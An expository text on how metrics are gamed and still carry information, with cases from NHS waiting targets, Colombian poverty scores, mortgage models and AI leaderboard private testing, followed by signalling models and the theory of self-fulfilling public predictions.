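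Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service without the target regime. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts Scotland's change from England's. Suppose the share of patients waiting more than six months drops from 30 to 15 per cent in England and from 30 to 25 per cent in Scotland. Scotland's 5-point drop is an estimate of what would have happened in England without the targets, so the estimated effect of the targets is the remaining 10 points of England's drop.

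Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland on the shares of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six, nine and twelve months. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both the published and unpublished figures, but the size of the effect differed between them, which is a reason for caution. Comparing the two countries removes trends common to both, but it can't remove false entries on English waiting lists, because only English managers risked losing their jobs.

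Outcomes that managers can't easily alter are more convincing evidence. Further research that added data on individual English hospitals found no apparent decline in other aspects of patient care, whereas a decline would be expected if staff had met the targets by neglecting everything else. In *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Davies says there is also good evidence that a rule limiting waits in emergency departments to four hours substantially reduced deaths. Editing the recorded waiting times would not have saved lives. Davies still thinks that poorly designed targets can do more harm than good.

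### A poverty score with a cutoff

Sometimes no second measure exists, and distortion has to be detected from the metric's own distribution. In the early 1990s, Colombia's government began using a census of the poor to target its social spending. Interviewers recorded details of each household and its dwelling, and a formula turned these into a poverty score. Households with scores below a cutoff could receive benefits such as health insurance.

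Without interference, eligibility scores should be spread smoothly, with no sharp drop in the number of families just above the cutoff. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found many more families just below the cutoff than just above it. This break appeared suddenly, after the government released the formula to local officials. Some households had received lower scores than their answers justified. Before the formula was released, politicians had influenced the system more crudely, by holding more of the interviews around local elections.

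The size of the break gives a rough count of the altered scores. Suppose a smooth curve would put 1,000 households in the band just below the cutoff and 1,000 in the band just above, and the records contain 1,300 and 700. About 300 households have probably been moved down, or about 23 per cent of those in the lower band. The method doesn't identify which ones, and it misses scores lowered well past the cutoff, where they blend in with the rest.

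A poverty score altered in this way might still separate the very poor from the comfortable. It is least reliable near the cutoff, where a small difference in score decides who gets health insurance. The stakes were there from the start, but officials became better able to manipulate the scores once they knew the formula.

### Mortgage models that expected too few defaults

A prediction can eventually be checked against the outcome. Lenders and investors in the United States used statistical models to estimate how likely a mortgage borrower was to default. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied how such models performed on subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006.

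During that time lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. Investors priced each loan using the information lenders reported, such as the borrower's credit score. A lender that keeps a loan also cares about things that are hard to record on a form, such as whether the borrower's job looks secure. A lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to find this out, or to refuse a borrower who seems risky in person but has good reported figures. As securitisation grew, loans with the same reported figures therefore became riskier.

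A model fitted to the older loans cannot account for this, which is an instance of the Lucas critique. Suppose lenders used to interview borrowers with a certain credit score and turn away the riskiest fifth. The model learns the default rate of the remaining four-fifths. Once lenders stop turning anyone away, the model still predicts the old rate for the whole group, which is too low. This can happen even if no one has falsified any data and the reported scores are accurate.

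When An and colleagues (2012) fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime loans made in 2003 and applied it to loans made in 2006, it predicted roughly 40 per cent too few defaults. The changed incentives that Rajan, Seru and Vig identify are real, but they explain only part of this error. House prices also fell after 2006, which made it harder for borrowers in trouble to sell or refinance. Default models have failed even in a period when this kind of securitisation hardly existed.

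### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

Companies that build AI models compete to rank highly on Arena, a public ranking that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. On the usual scale, a model 100 points ahead of another beats it about 64 per cent of the time.

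*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the ranking using records of two million of these contests. It found that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best performer. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes random error and the highest score's error is usually positive. If *s* is the typical size of that error (the standard error), the best of two identical versions will score on average 0.56*s* above its true strength, the best of ten about 1.5*s* and the best of 27 about 2*s*. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, and the margins of error on the copies' scores imply an *s* of about 11 points. The average inflation would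 then be about 6, 17 and 22 points for two, ten and 27 versions.

The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that a gap of this size is within the expected noise, but a company that can choose among many private scores benefits from that noise. In a second trial, two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

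The overall effect of private testing is disputed. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions raises the score by about 100 points, but elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena replied that the simulated figures depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning just under 52 per cent of votes.

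New votes remove the luck but not any real difference in how much Arena's voters like a version. Arena sees that as a benefit, since private tests help companies find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how well the voters' taste matches quality elsewhere. Singh and colleagues tested this by training models on varying amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but there was little benefit on other tasks. The same pattern appears when state test scores rise while NAEP scores stay flat. Arena pointed out that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

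Meta's Llama 4 entry had already raised the same concern. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute. Singh and most of the co-authors worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, and by June 2026 these sales brought in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

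Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release, and it has filtered out users with abnormal voting patterns. The table compares the five main recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with Arena's October 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

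| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the company |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Companies may test several, within the system's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | The policy contains no such rule |
| Show models to voters mainly where scores are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
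| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The preliminary mark deals with lucky scores, which were the best-documented problem, but companies can still use private tests to find the version that voters like most. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a company could still raise its model's rank by casting strategic votes, submitting requests that suit the model, or entering irrelevant extra models. In June 2026 Arena also launched a separate ranking of AI agents that uses signs of how the work went, such as whether the user downloaded the resulting files, and companies can now aim at those signs too.

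### Why the size varies

Campbell's law describes a tendency, and its size varies widely across these cases. State test scores drifted from NAEP by a twentieth of a standard deviation every two years, while a mortgage model missed a large share of defaults. Forged answer sheets and unsound loans can't be measured on a common scale, so averaging them into a typical amount of distortion would be a mistake. The cases are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to study metrics they already suspect, which makes distortion look more common than it is, but they can count only the gaming that leaves traces, which has the opposite effect.

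Distortion was easiest where the measured party, or someone acting for it, could alter the record, as in Chicago's classrooms and Colombia's town halls. A sharp cutoff made even a small alteration worthwhile. Real improvement required a way to raise the metric by doing the work better. Fourth-grade teachers seem to have had one in mathematics, and hospitals could treat patients sooner. The same pressure makes some people work better and leads others to cheat, so a target can produce both real gains and false figures, and an official who finds one has not ruled out the other.

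## When a metric that can be gamed still carries information

Gaming a metric doesn't always make it less informative. In a well-known model of hiring, applicants work hard to look good in ways that are of no use to employers, yet employers learn exactly how good each applicant is. This result assumes that better applicants find it easier to look good. Later models relax that assumption and can be used to work out how much information remains.

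### A costly signal that sorts people perfectly

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence considered employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. Education need not make anybody more productive in this model. It only has to take less money or effort for productive people than for others.

Suppose half of all applicants are worth 200 to a firm and the other half are worth 100. A year of study costs a productive applicant 25 and a less productive one 50. The firm pays 200 to anyone who has studied for at least three years and 100 to everyone else. Three years of study raises an applicant's pay by 100 but costs productive applicants 75 and the others 150, so only the productive ones study. The firm therefore identifies every applicant correctly and has no reason to change its rule. Any requirement between two and four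 years would work equally well, so LSE's lecture notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) describe an infinite number of equilibria with perfect information.

Economists call the condition on costs single crossing: raising the metric a little further always takes less money or effort for people of higher quality. If it holds, everyone may inflate the metric, but people of higher quality still end up with higher values, and a decision-maker who understands the inflation can infer their quality. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that no other decision rule could then be more accurate.

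A signal can sort applicants perfectly and still leave all of them worse off. Without any signal, the firm in the example would pay everybody the average value, 150. With the three-year requirement, less productive applicants get 100, and productive ones get 200 minus the 75 they spent on studying, or 125. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes more generally that a free market can produce too much information, because the information may be worth less to society than it costs to produce.

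### Two reasons for a high score

Now suppose that some of the less productive applicants enjoy studying, so a year costs them only 20. Of every 100 applicants, 50 are productive, 40 are less productive and dislike studying, and 10 are less productive but enjoy it. The firm can't screen out those 10 by requiring more years, because studying costs them less than it costs productive applicants, so they would finish any course that a productive applicant would. With a three-year requirement, 60 applicants qualify, and 50 of them are productive. The firm cuts their pay from 200 to their average value, about 183, and studying is still worthwhile for all 60.

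The qualification raises the probability that an applicant is productive from 50 to 83 per cent, but no longer proves it. Streb (2006) analysed a model of this kind, with two levels of ability and two levels of taste for study. Sorting is still perfect in that model if an extended version of the single-crossing condition holds. Otherwise, the signal is only partly informative, though workers with more education are still more likely to be productive.

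Frankel and Kartik treat both differences as matters of degree. They built on a framework that Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel introduced in 1996, and set out their general theory in *Muddled Information* (2019). In the simplest version, each person has an underlying quality η (eta), which is the value the metric would take if nobody responded to it, and a gaming ability γ (gamma). The metric that the decision-maker sees is

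x = η + mβγ

where β (beta) is the weight the decision gives to the metric and m measures how easily people can shift it. If β is 0.5, each extra point on the metric improves a person's outcome by half a point. Gaming ability can stand for skill, for the money to pay an expert, or for a willingness to cheat. The number m can also stand for stakes, since people will shift a metric further if the result matters more to them.

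The formula follows from assuming that each point a person adds to the metric costs more than the one before, and that costs rise more slowly for people with high gaming ability. A person keeps adding points until the next one would cost more than the β it brings in. With Frankel and Kartik's cost function, the person stops after mβγ points.

Suppose a search engine has to rank two websites, and m is 1. Site A has a quality of 60 and a gaming ability of 20. Site B has a quality of 50 and a gaming ability of 40, because its owner is good at search engine optimisation (adjusting a page so that it ranks higher). If the search engine gives the metric no weight, neither owner games it and the sites score 60 and 50. At a weight of 0.5 both score 70, and the search engine can't tell them apart. At a weight of 1 they score 80 and 90, so the worse site ranks higher.

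In Spence's model, a high score indicates high quality because high-quality people find it easier to raise their scores. When people differ in gaming ability as well as quality, a single score isn't enough to determine both, because a high score can come from high quality, high gaming ability or some of each. The more the decision depends on the score, the more of the difference between people's scores comes from gaming.

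### How much weight the metric can bear

The size of the loss is easy to calculate if quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated. The variance of the metric is then the variance of quality plus the variance that gaming adds, which is m²β²Var(γ). It helps to combine the fixed quantities into one number, κ (kappa):

κ = m²Var(γ)/Var(η)

κ is the variance that gaming would add at full weight (β = 1), divided by the variance in quality. If κ is 4, gaming at full weight would spread scores twice as widely as real differences in quality do, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

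R-squared, the share of the variation in quality that the metric accounts for, then works out as

R² = 1/(1 + κβ²)

The same expression gives the metric's weight in the best-fitting straight-line prediction of quality. If only half of the variation in a metric reflects quality, someone who scores ten points above average is on average five points better.

A decision-maker who uses the best-fitting weight faces a circular problem. Suppose κ is 4 and an analyst fits the weight to old data, from a time when nobody had a reason to game. The metric was perfectly accurate then, so the analyst chooses a weight of 1. People respond, R-squared drops to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the best-fitting weight is now 0.2 as well. But at a weight of 0.2 people would game much less, and R-squared would rise to about 0.86. A weight is consistent with itself only if it is the best-fitting weight for the behaviour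 that it causes, so that β = 1/(1 + κβ²). Rearranged, the condition is

κβ³ + β = 1

When κ is 4, a weight of 0.5 satisfies the equation, because 4 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 1. The table gives the solution for several values of κ. Frankel and Kartik report the value 0.68, and the others follow from the same equation.

| κ | R-squared if the decision gives the metric full weight | Self-consistent weight, which equals R-squared |
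|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Frankel and Kartik call the self-consistent weight a fixed point and interpret it in two ways. A single powerful decision-maker, such as a large search engine, may reach it by adjusting the rule until new data give no reason to change it, though such retraining does not always converge. The fixed point can also describe a competitive market, such as one in which many banks lend on the basis of credit scores. A bank that gives the scores more or less weight than the current data justify will lose out to its rivals, so all the banks end up near the same weight. The fixed point is not the most accurate weight possible, because a decision-maker who deliberately sets a lower weight can reduce gaming further.

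The numbers in the last column are surprisingly high. With κ at 9, gaming at full weight would spread people three times as widely as quality does, yet the metric still accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in quality. R-squared falls to 0.2 only when κ reaches 100, and to 0.1 only when κ reaches 900. The loop limits the damage because decision-makers who rely less on an unreliable metric also reduce the reward for gaming it.

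That protection depends on somebody lowering the weight, and the middle column shows what happens if nobody does. A decision-maker who keeps taking the metric at face value does worse than one who ignores it when κ is above 1. Ignoring the metric and treating everybody as average gives an average squared error equal to the variance of quality. The error is κ times as large if the decision-maker gives the metric full weight, even after correctly subtracting the average amount of gaming.

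Many real metrics resemble the middle column more than the last. *U.S. News & World Report* chose the weights in its law school ranking formula rather than fitting them to a separate record of school quality. A school district that pays a fixed bonus for each test point also uses a weight that doesn't adjust automatically. Fitting a weight requires data on the underlying quality. A lender gets such data when borrowers repay or default, but a district may never find out how much mathematics its pupils know.

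### Equal and unequal gaming

κ depends on the variance of gaming ability but not on its average. If everyone has the same gaming ability, κ is zero however large that ability is, so no information is lost, just as when coaching gave every pupil the same ten points. Frankel and Kartik stress that information is lost in their model because some website owners do more search engine optimisation than others and some students have better access to test preparation, not merely because these practices exist.

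A large amount of gaming can reduce a metric's information less than a small amount. If every applicant to a university takes the same preparation course and gains 50 points, the test is as informative as before. But if one applicant in ten has a tutor who can add 30 points, the ranking becomes less reliable, even though the average rises by only three points.

Even when everyone games a metric equally, it can lose information if it has a ceiling. On a test marked out of 100, a coaching course that adds ten points raises a 90 to 100 but can't raise a 100, so two students who were ten points apart now have the same score. Frankel and Kartik show that information can be lost in this way even when people don't differ in gaming ability.

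An inflated average shows that people have gamed a metric. Researchers also need to know how much the inflation varies from one party to the next to tell whether the metric can still separate good from bad, as in the comparison of American state tests with the national test.

### Higher stakes, linked abilities and more observers

Frankel and Kartik show in *Muddled Information* that higher stakes make a metric more informative about gaming ability and less informative about quality. In the uncorrelated example, the shares of variation in quality and in gaming ability that the metric accounts for add up to one. As κ rises from 1 to 9, the share for quality falls from 68 to 40 per cent and the share for gaming ability rises from 32 to 60 per cent, so the metric becomes a better guide to gaming ability than to quality. Campbell's law, in its claim about corrupted indicators, predicts the same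 direction of change. The model adds a reason for the change and shows that the decline in information about quality can be gradual.

The correlation between quality and the ability to game the metric can matter as much as the stakes. Students who were taught well at school may also have parents who can pay for test preparation, which makes the correlation positive. On a shopping site it may be negative, because sellers who are willing to buy fake reviews may also skimp on quality. When κ is 4, the self-consistent weight is 0.5 for each of the correlations below, but the amount of information the metric carries is very different.

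| Correlation between quality and gaming ability | Self-consistent weight | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

When ability and gaming are positively correlated, gaming mostly raises people who were already near the top, so it widens the gaps between scores more than it changes their order, whereas a negative correlation means that gaming lifts weaker people past stronger ones. A positive correlation is good for accuracy but not necessarily for fairness. If wealthy students are both better taught and better coached, the test still ranks students reasonably accurately, but the gap between rich and poor students grows.

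A strongly negative correlation can also let the loop settle in more than one place. Frankel and Kartik prove that there is only one positive self-consistent weight when the correlation is zero or positive, but there can be several when it is negative. In their extreme example, the correlation is −0.99 and κ is a little under 0.06. Solving their equation gives weights of roughly 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8, and R-squared is 0.99 at the lowest weight but only 0.38 at the highest. At the highest weight, gaming by low-quality parties has squeezed the scores so close together that the decision-maker has to magnify the small differences that remain, and the magnified reward keeps the gaming going. The same people and metric could therefore settle into a state where the metric is almost perfect or one where it is rather poor. Correlations this strong are probably rare, but the example shows that a bad outcome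 doesn't necessarily mean the metric itself was hopeless.

*Muddled Information* also warns that making a metric more widely available can make it less informative for the people who already use it. Suppose lenders use a credit score for which κ is 1 and R-squared is 0.68, and then share it with landlords. If borrowers care as much about renting a flat as about getting a loan, the stakes double. Because κ contains the square of m, it rises from 1 to 4, and R-squared falls to 0.5 for the lenders as well as the landlords.

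Whether landlords gain more than lenders lose depends on what other information the landlords could have used. A metric that nobody has used before is accurate partly because nobody has used it, so its past accuracy may make it look more informative than it will be once people rely on it.

### Reports from a party that wants to keep its reputation

In these models a person chooses once how much to game, and the decision-maker then acts. But many metrics come out repeatedly, and each new figure changes what observers believe. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, and its main example is an investor who finances a startup.

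The startup is either viable or not, and only its founders know which. The investor sees a stream of performance figures, such as the number of users. A viable startup's figures tend to grow at a steady rate, with random ups and downs, while an unviable startup's figures tend to stay flat unless the founders secretly pay to boost them, for instance through special promotions. Boosting at full strength makes the figures grow at the same rate as a viable startup's. From time to time the investor gets a chance to withdraw, and does so if the startup's reputation, meaning the probability that it is viable, has fallen below a certain level.

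Founders who care little about the future never boost, because boosting costs money now and only pays off later. More patient founders boost hardest when their reputation is right at the level where the investor would withdraw, because boosting makes the most difference there. They have less reason to boost when their reputation is excellent, since they are in no danger, or when it is terrible, since boosting is no longer worth the cost.

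Expected performance therefore spikes just before the end. Suppose a viable startup's figures grow by 10 per cent a month. If investors think a startup is 80 per cent likely to be viable, and an unviable one wouldn't boost its figures at that point, they should expect average growth of 8 per cent. Later, they think it is only 50 per cent likely to be viable, but an unviable startup would now be boosting at nine-tenths of full strength, which produces 9 per cent growth. Expected growth is then half of 10 per cent plus half of 9 per cent, or 9.5 per cent, which is higher than before even though investors have become more suspicious.

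Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies such as Theranos, WeWork and Luckin Coffee reported impressive figures shortly before investors pulled out. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. People remember the companies that collapsed after a spectacular year, so a fair test would have to compare them with the many that had spectacular years and did not collapse.

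More accurate reports don't always help the investor. If the reports are pure noise, the investor learns nothing from them. If they are extremely precise and the investor can withdraw quickly, an unviable startup that didn't boost would be found out almost at once, so it boosts aggressively and the investor learns almost nothing useful. Reports with a moderate amount of noise are more valuable than either. An investor who rarely gets a chance to withdraw avoids this problem, and can sometimes learn more than one who can withdraw quickly, because founders have less reason to boost and precise reports soon reveal whether the startup is viable.

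As both sides become extremely patient, the reports stop being informative. The investor can't credibly promise to ignore bad figures in future, so a founder who cares about the distant future always has a reason to avoid them, and imitates a viable company nearly all the time. Viable and unviable startups then produce almost the same figures, so the investor can't use them to tell the two apart.

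This conclusion is much bleaker than the one from the table of weights, where some information remained even at extreme values of κ. The difference comes partly from the assumptions Ekmekci and colleagues make. In their model, an unviable startup can copy a viable one perfectly and would rather pay for the copying than lose its funding, while a viable startup can't do anything extra to stand out. In Spence's model, productive applicants avoid being imitated by studying for longer than the others are willing to. A viable company might do something similar by inviting an outside audit that a weak company couldn't risk, and its reports would then be more informative than the model of Ekmekci and colleagues implies.

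### When the effort is worth something

All of these models leave things out. Frankel and Kartik consider only decision rules in which every extra point is worth the same, which excludes thresholds such as an eight-minute ambulance target or a cutoff for health insurance. Their decision-maker also cares only about accuracy, so the model doesn't count the hours people waste on gaming as a loss. Nor does it count any damage to the work the metric was meant to monitor, which was the other half of Campbell's law.

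The model's most important simplification is that gaming improves only the metric. A student in the model who prepares for a test gets a higher score but learns nothing. Real preparation usually involves some learning, and if every point gained came with a matching gain in knowledge, the score would be fully accurate again. A university may also want students who can prepare well. Frankel and Kartik recognise this, and show that some of their advice reverses if the decision-maker cares enough about gaming ability for its own sake.

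A university entrance exam in Brazil, the ENEM, provided an unusually good way to test this. It began in 1998 to measure the quality of secondary schools, and a student's own result mattered little. In 2009 the government redesigned it so that universities could use it for admissions. The federal universities, which are free and highly selective, switched to it at different times over the following years. As a result, final-year students in some states took the exam with a place at a top university at stake, while similar students in other states took the same exam with little to gain.

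Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, used these differences in timing to estimate the effect of the higher stakes. Among students who would probably have taken the test anyway, they compared changes in states that had switched with changes in states that hadn't. The gap in average scores between private and public school students grew by about 10 per cent. This was because private school students' scores rose, especially at schools with a curriculum built around test preparation. So far this is consistent with unequal gaming, since many poorer families can't afford such schools or private courses.

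However, the scores became more informative about how students did at university. Their correlation with whether students stayed on and graduated rose by roughly 10 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure. It also rose among students on the same degree course, which makes it unlikely that high scorers did better only because their scores got them into better courses.

The answers to individual questions suggest why. Preparing for the ENEM apparently involved more than learning a few tricks. Private school students improved across a wide range of skills in the school and university curriculum, and they tended to improve most in the skills that best predicted success at university.

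This finding is compatible with the algebra in *Muddled Information*, because the two papers measure information about different things. Suppose success at university depends equally on what students would score without preparing and on their ability to prepare, and that these two qualities are uncorrelated and equally spread out. A test without stakes measures the unprepared score perfectly but accounts for only half of the variation in success. If the stakes rise until each point of ability to prepare adds half a point to the score, R-squared for the unprepared score drops from 1 to 0.8, as Frankel and Kartik would predict, while R-squared for success rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But if the stakes rise so far that each point of ability to prepare adds three points, R-squared for success falls to 0.8.

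Whether gaming has made a metric less informative depends on what the metric is meant to measure. The score people would get if nothing depended on it is a convenient benchmark, but it isn't always the quality that matters. Students may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them, in which case their scores partly reflect motivation. Researchers therefore have reason for some caution when they use a low-stakes test to check a high-stakes one.

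It is unclear how far the Brazilian result extends. Reyes and colleagues could not tell whether the scores also became better at predicting earnings, because their wage data came too early in people's careers. The ENEM is also a broad exam, with 180 questions and an essay, and students had to answer it themselves. A narrower test would leave more room for tricks, and when teachers change answers afterwards, as some did in Chicago, the added points reflect no skill of the pupil's.

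## When a published prediction can still come true

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts, as the rumour about the bank did. In the 1920s one economist concluded that public forecasts of the economy were bound to fail. Later mathematical work showed that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's influence and still predict the outcome correctly, though such a forecast may contain no information.

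### Morgenstern's objection

The Harvard Economic Service forecast business conditions from a set of curves. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who had spent time at Harvard, attacked its method in a 1928 book. As Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) recounts, Morgenstern thought the economy too complex to follow regular patterns. He also argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". For example, if a trusted forecaster announces that prices will fall next spring, merchants may sell at once, and prices fall in the winter instead. A new forecast that allows for the early selling will cause a further reaction. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do, and saw no end to the chain of guesses.

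*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that Morgenstern believed this difficulty affected predictions about society in general but not predictions of natural events. Announcing an eclipse, for example, doesn't change the moon's path.

### The reply of 1954

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered the objection that people's reactions to a published prediction will make it false. Herbert Simon did so separately the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody else hears them. They studied market prices, while Simon studied election forecasts.

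Let *p* be the published prediction and R(*p*) the outcome that follows from publishing it. R is called the response function. The prediction comes true if *p* = R(*p*), that is, if *p* is a fixed point of R, like the self-consistent weight in Frankel and Kartik's model. All three economists relied on the result that a fixed point exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

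The proof is short when the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The gap between outcome and forecast is R(*p*) − *p*. It is zero or positive at a forecast of 0, because no candidate can get less than nothing, and zero or negative at a forecast of 1, because no candidate can get more than every vote. The gap is continuous because R is, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, where R(*p*) = *p*. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result.

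Two invented elections show how this works. In one, voters like to back a winner, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. The candidate would get 50 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and gains 0.4 of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50. The response function is then

R(*p*) = 0.5 + 0.4(*p* − 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

Setting *p* = 0.3 + 0.4*p* gives 0.6*p* = 0.3, so the forecast that comes true is 0.50.

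In the other election, voters turn towards whoever is behind, an underdog effect. The candidate would get 60 per cent without a forecast, and loses 0.4 of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50:

R(*p*) = 0.6 − 0.4(*p* − 0.5) = 0.8 − 0.4*p*

Now 1.4*p* = 0.8, so the forecast that comes true is about 0.57. If a pollster publishes the correct private figure, 60 per cent, the candidate will get 56. If the pollster revises the forecast to 56, the candidate will get 57.6, and a forecast of 57.6 will lead to just under 57. Morgenstern was right that this chain never ends, but each correction is only 0.4 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 57.1.

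The direction of the response also affects how accurate a pollster looks. Suppose the pollster overestimates the unpublished share by ten points in each election, publishing 60 per cent in the first and 70 in the second. The bandwagon effect raises the first candidate's share from 50 to 54 per cent, so the forecast appears to be off by only six points. The underdog effect lowers the second candidate's share from 60 to 52 per cent, so that forecast appears to be off by 18 points.

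Some experimental evidence supports the bandwagon effect. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* describes a survey experiment in which people who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to vote for it. The experiment found no evidence of an underdog effect. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong both effects are.

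### When several forecasts would come true

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Suppose a union publishes a forecast of how many workers will join a strike. A fifth of the workers will strike whatever happens, and another fifth never will. The rest will join if they expect turnout to be high enough, and the turnout they require is spread evenly between 40 and 60 per cent. If everyone believes the forecast, turnout will be 20 per cent for any forecast up to 40 per cent, rise by three points for each point of forecast between 40 and 60, and stay at 80 per cent for any higher forecast. The graph of R is roughly S-shaped, and R has three fixed points, at 20, 50 and 80 per cent.

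The forecast of 50 is fragile, because announcing 51 would produce a turnout of 53. The forecasts of 20 and 80 are robust, and either would come exactly true. A union that wants a strike can publish 80 per cent, and an employer who doesn't can publish 20. If the workers believe either forecast, it will come true, so the forecaster in effect chooses the outcome.

Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) models groups like this one, in which people do what they expect others to do. If the members fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't, so the forecaster's credibility matters more than their insight.

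### Jumps, unknown responses and the search for *p*

Many institutions change their response abruptly when a prediction crosses a cutoff. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a set level. Suppose a student has a 60 per cent chance of graduating without help and a 90 per cent chance with it, and the counsellors help anybody with a forecast under 80 per cent. Any forecast under 80 then raises the chance to 90, while any forecast of 80 or more leaves it at 60, so no single forecast can come true. Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, cite Henshel's argument that continuous responses are so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies.

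In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of markets under uncertainty and found that, even in economies that look well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Where a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to know R to calculate it, and R depends partly on how many people believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera concludes that forecasters may never find the right number. In the underdog election, if only half the voters pay attention, the response is half as strong and R(*p*) becomes 0.7 − 0.2*p*. The correct forecast is then 58.3 per cent instead of 57.1. The difference is small, but with the striking workers a similar misjudgement could move the outcome from one fixed point to another.

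The proof also gives no way of finding *p* when R is unknown. A forecaster could publish numbers and watch what follows, but an election happens only once. Polakow and colleagues write that the 1954 papers showed only that a correct public prediction was possible. John Muth nevertheless built on them in 1961 when he proposed rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are right on average given what they know. Modigliani and Simon both viewed that theory negatively.

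### Calibrated forecasts when responses jump

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids all three problems by setting a weaker requirement. Many forecasts about different people must be calibrated, so that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, but no single forecast has to come exactly true. The forecaster may also use chance to decide what to publish.

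Randomising the forecasts solves the counsellors' problem. The forecaster can give two-thirds of the students, picked at random, a forecast of 79.9 per cent and the rest a forecast of 80. The counsellors help the first group, of whom 90 per cent graduate, while 60 per cent of the others graduate without help. Overall, 80 per cent graduate, so the forecasts are about right on average. Checking the two forecasts separately would show that they are off by about 10 and 20 points, but a check that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike will not detect these errors.

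A head teacher who wanted as many graduates as possible would give every student a forecast below 80 per cent. Then 90 per cent would graduate, so the forecasts would be badly calibrated.

Perdomo's definition covers much more than the overall average. A test is a function *c*(*x*, *p*) of a person's recorded features *x* and the forecast *p*. If *y* is the outcome, the forecasts pass when the average of

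*c*(*x*, *p*) × (*y* − *p*)

is within a small margin of zero. If *c* is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is the kind of match that the economists of 1954 had in mind. If *c* is 1 for rural students and 0 for everyone else, it checks whether forecasts for rural students run too high or too low. Forecasts that pass a whole collection of such tests are multicalibrated.

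To find such forecasts, Perdomo turns the problem into one that looks harder and that other researchers had already solved, called online calibration.

1. Imagine a game with many rounds. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule for turning features into forecasts. An opponent who knows the rule then chooses a person and an outcome, and may try to make the forecast wrong.
2. Choose an algorithm that keeps the total error on every test small whatever the opponent does. Several known algorithms hold it to roughly the square root of the number of rounds, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero.
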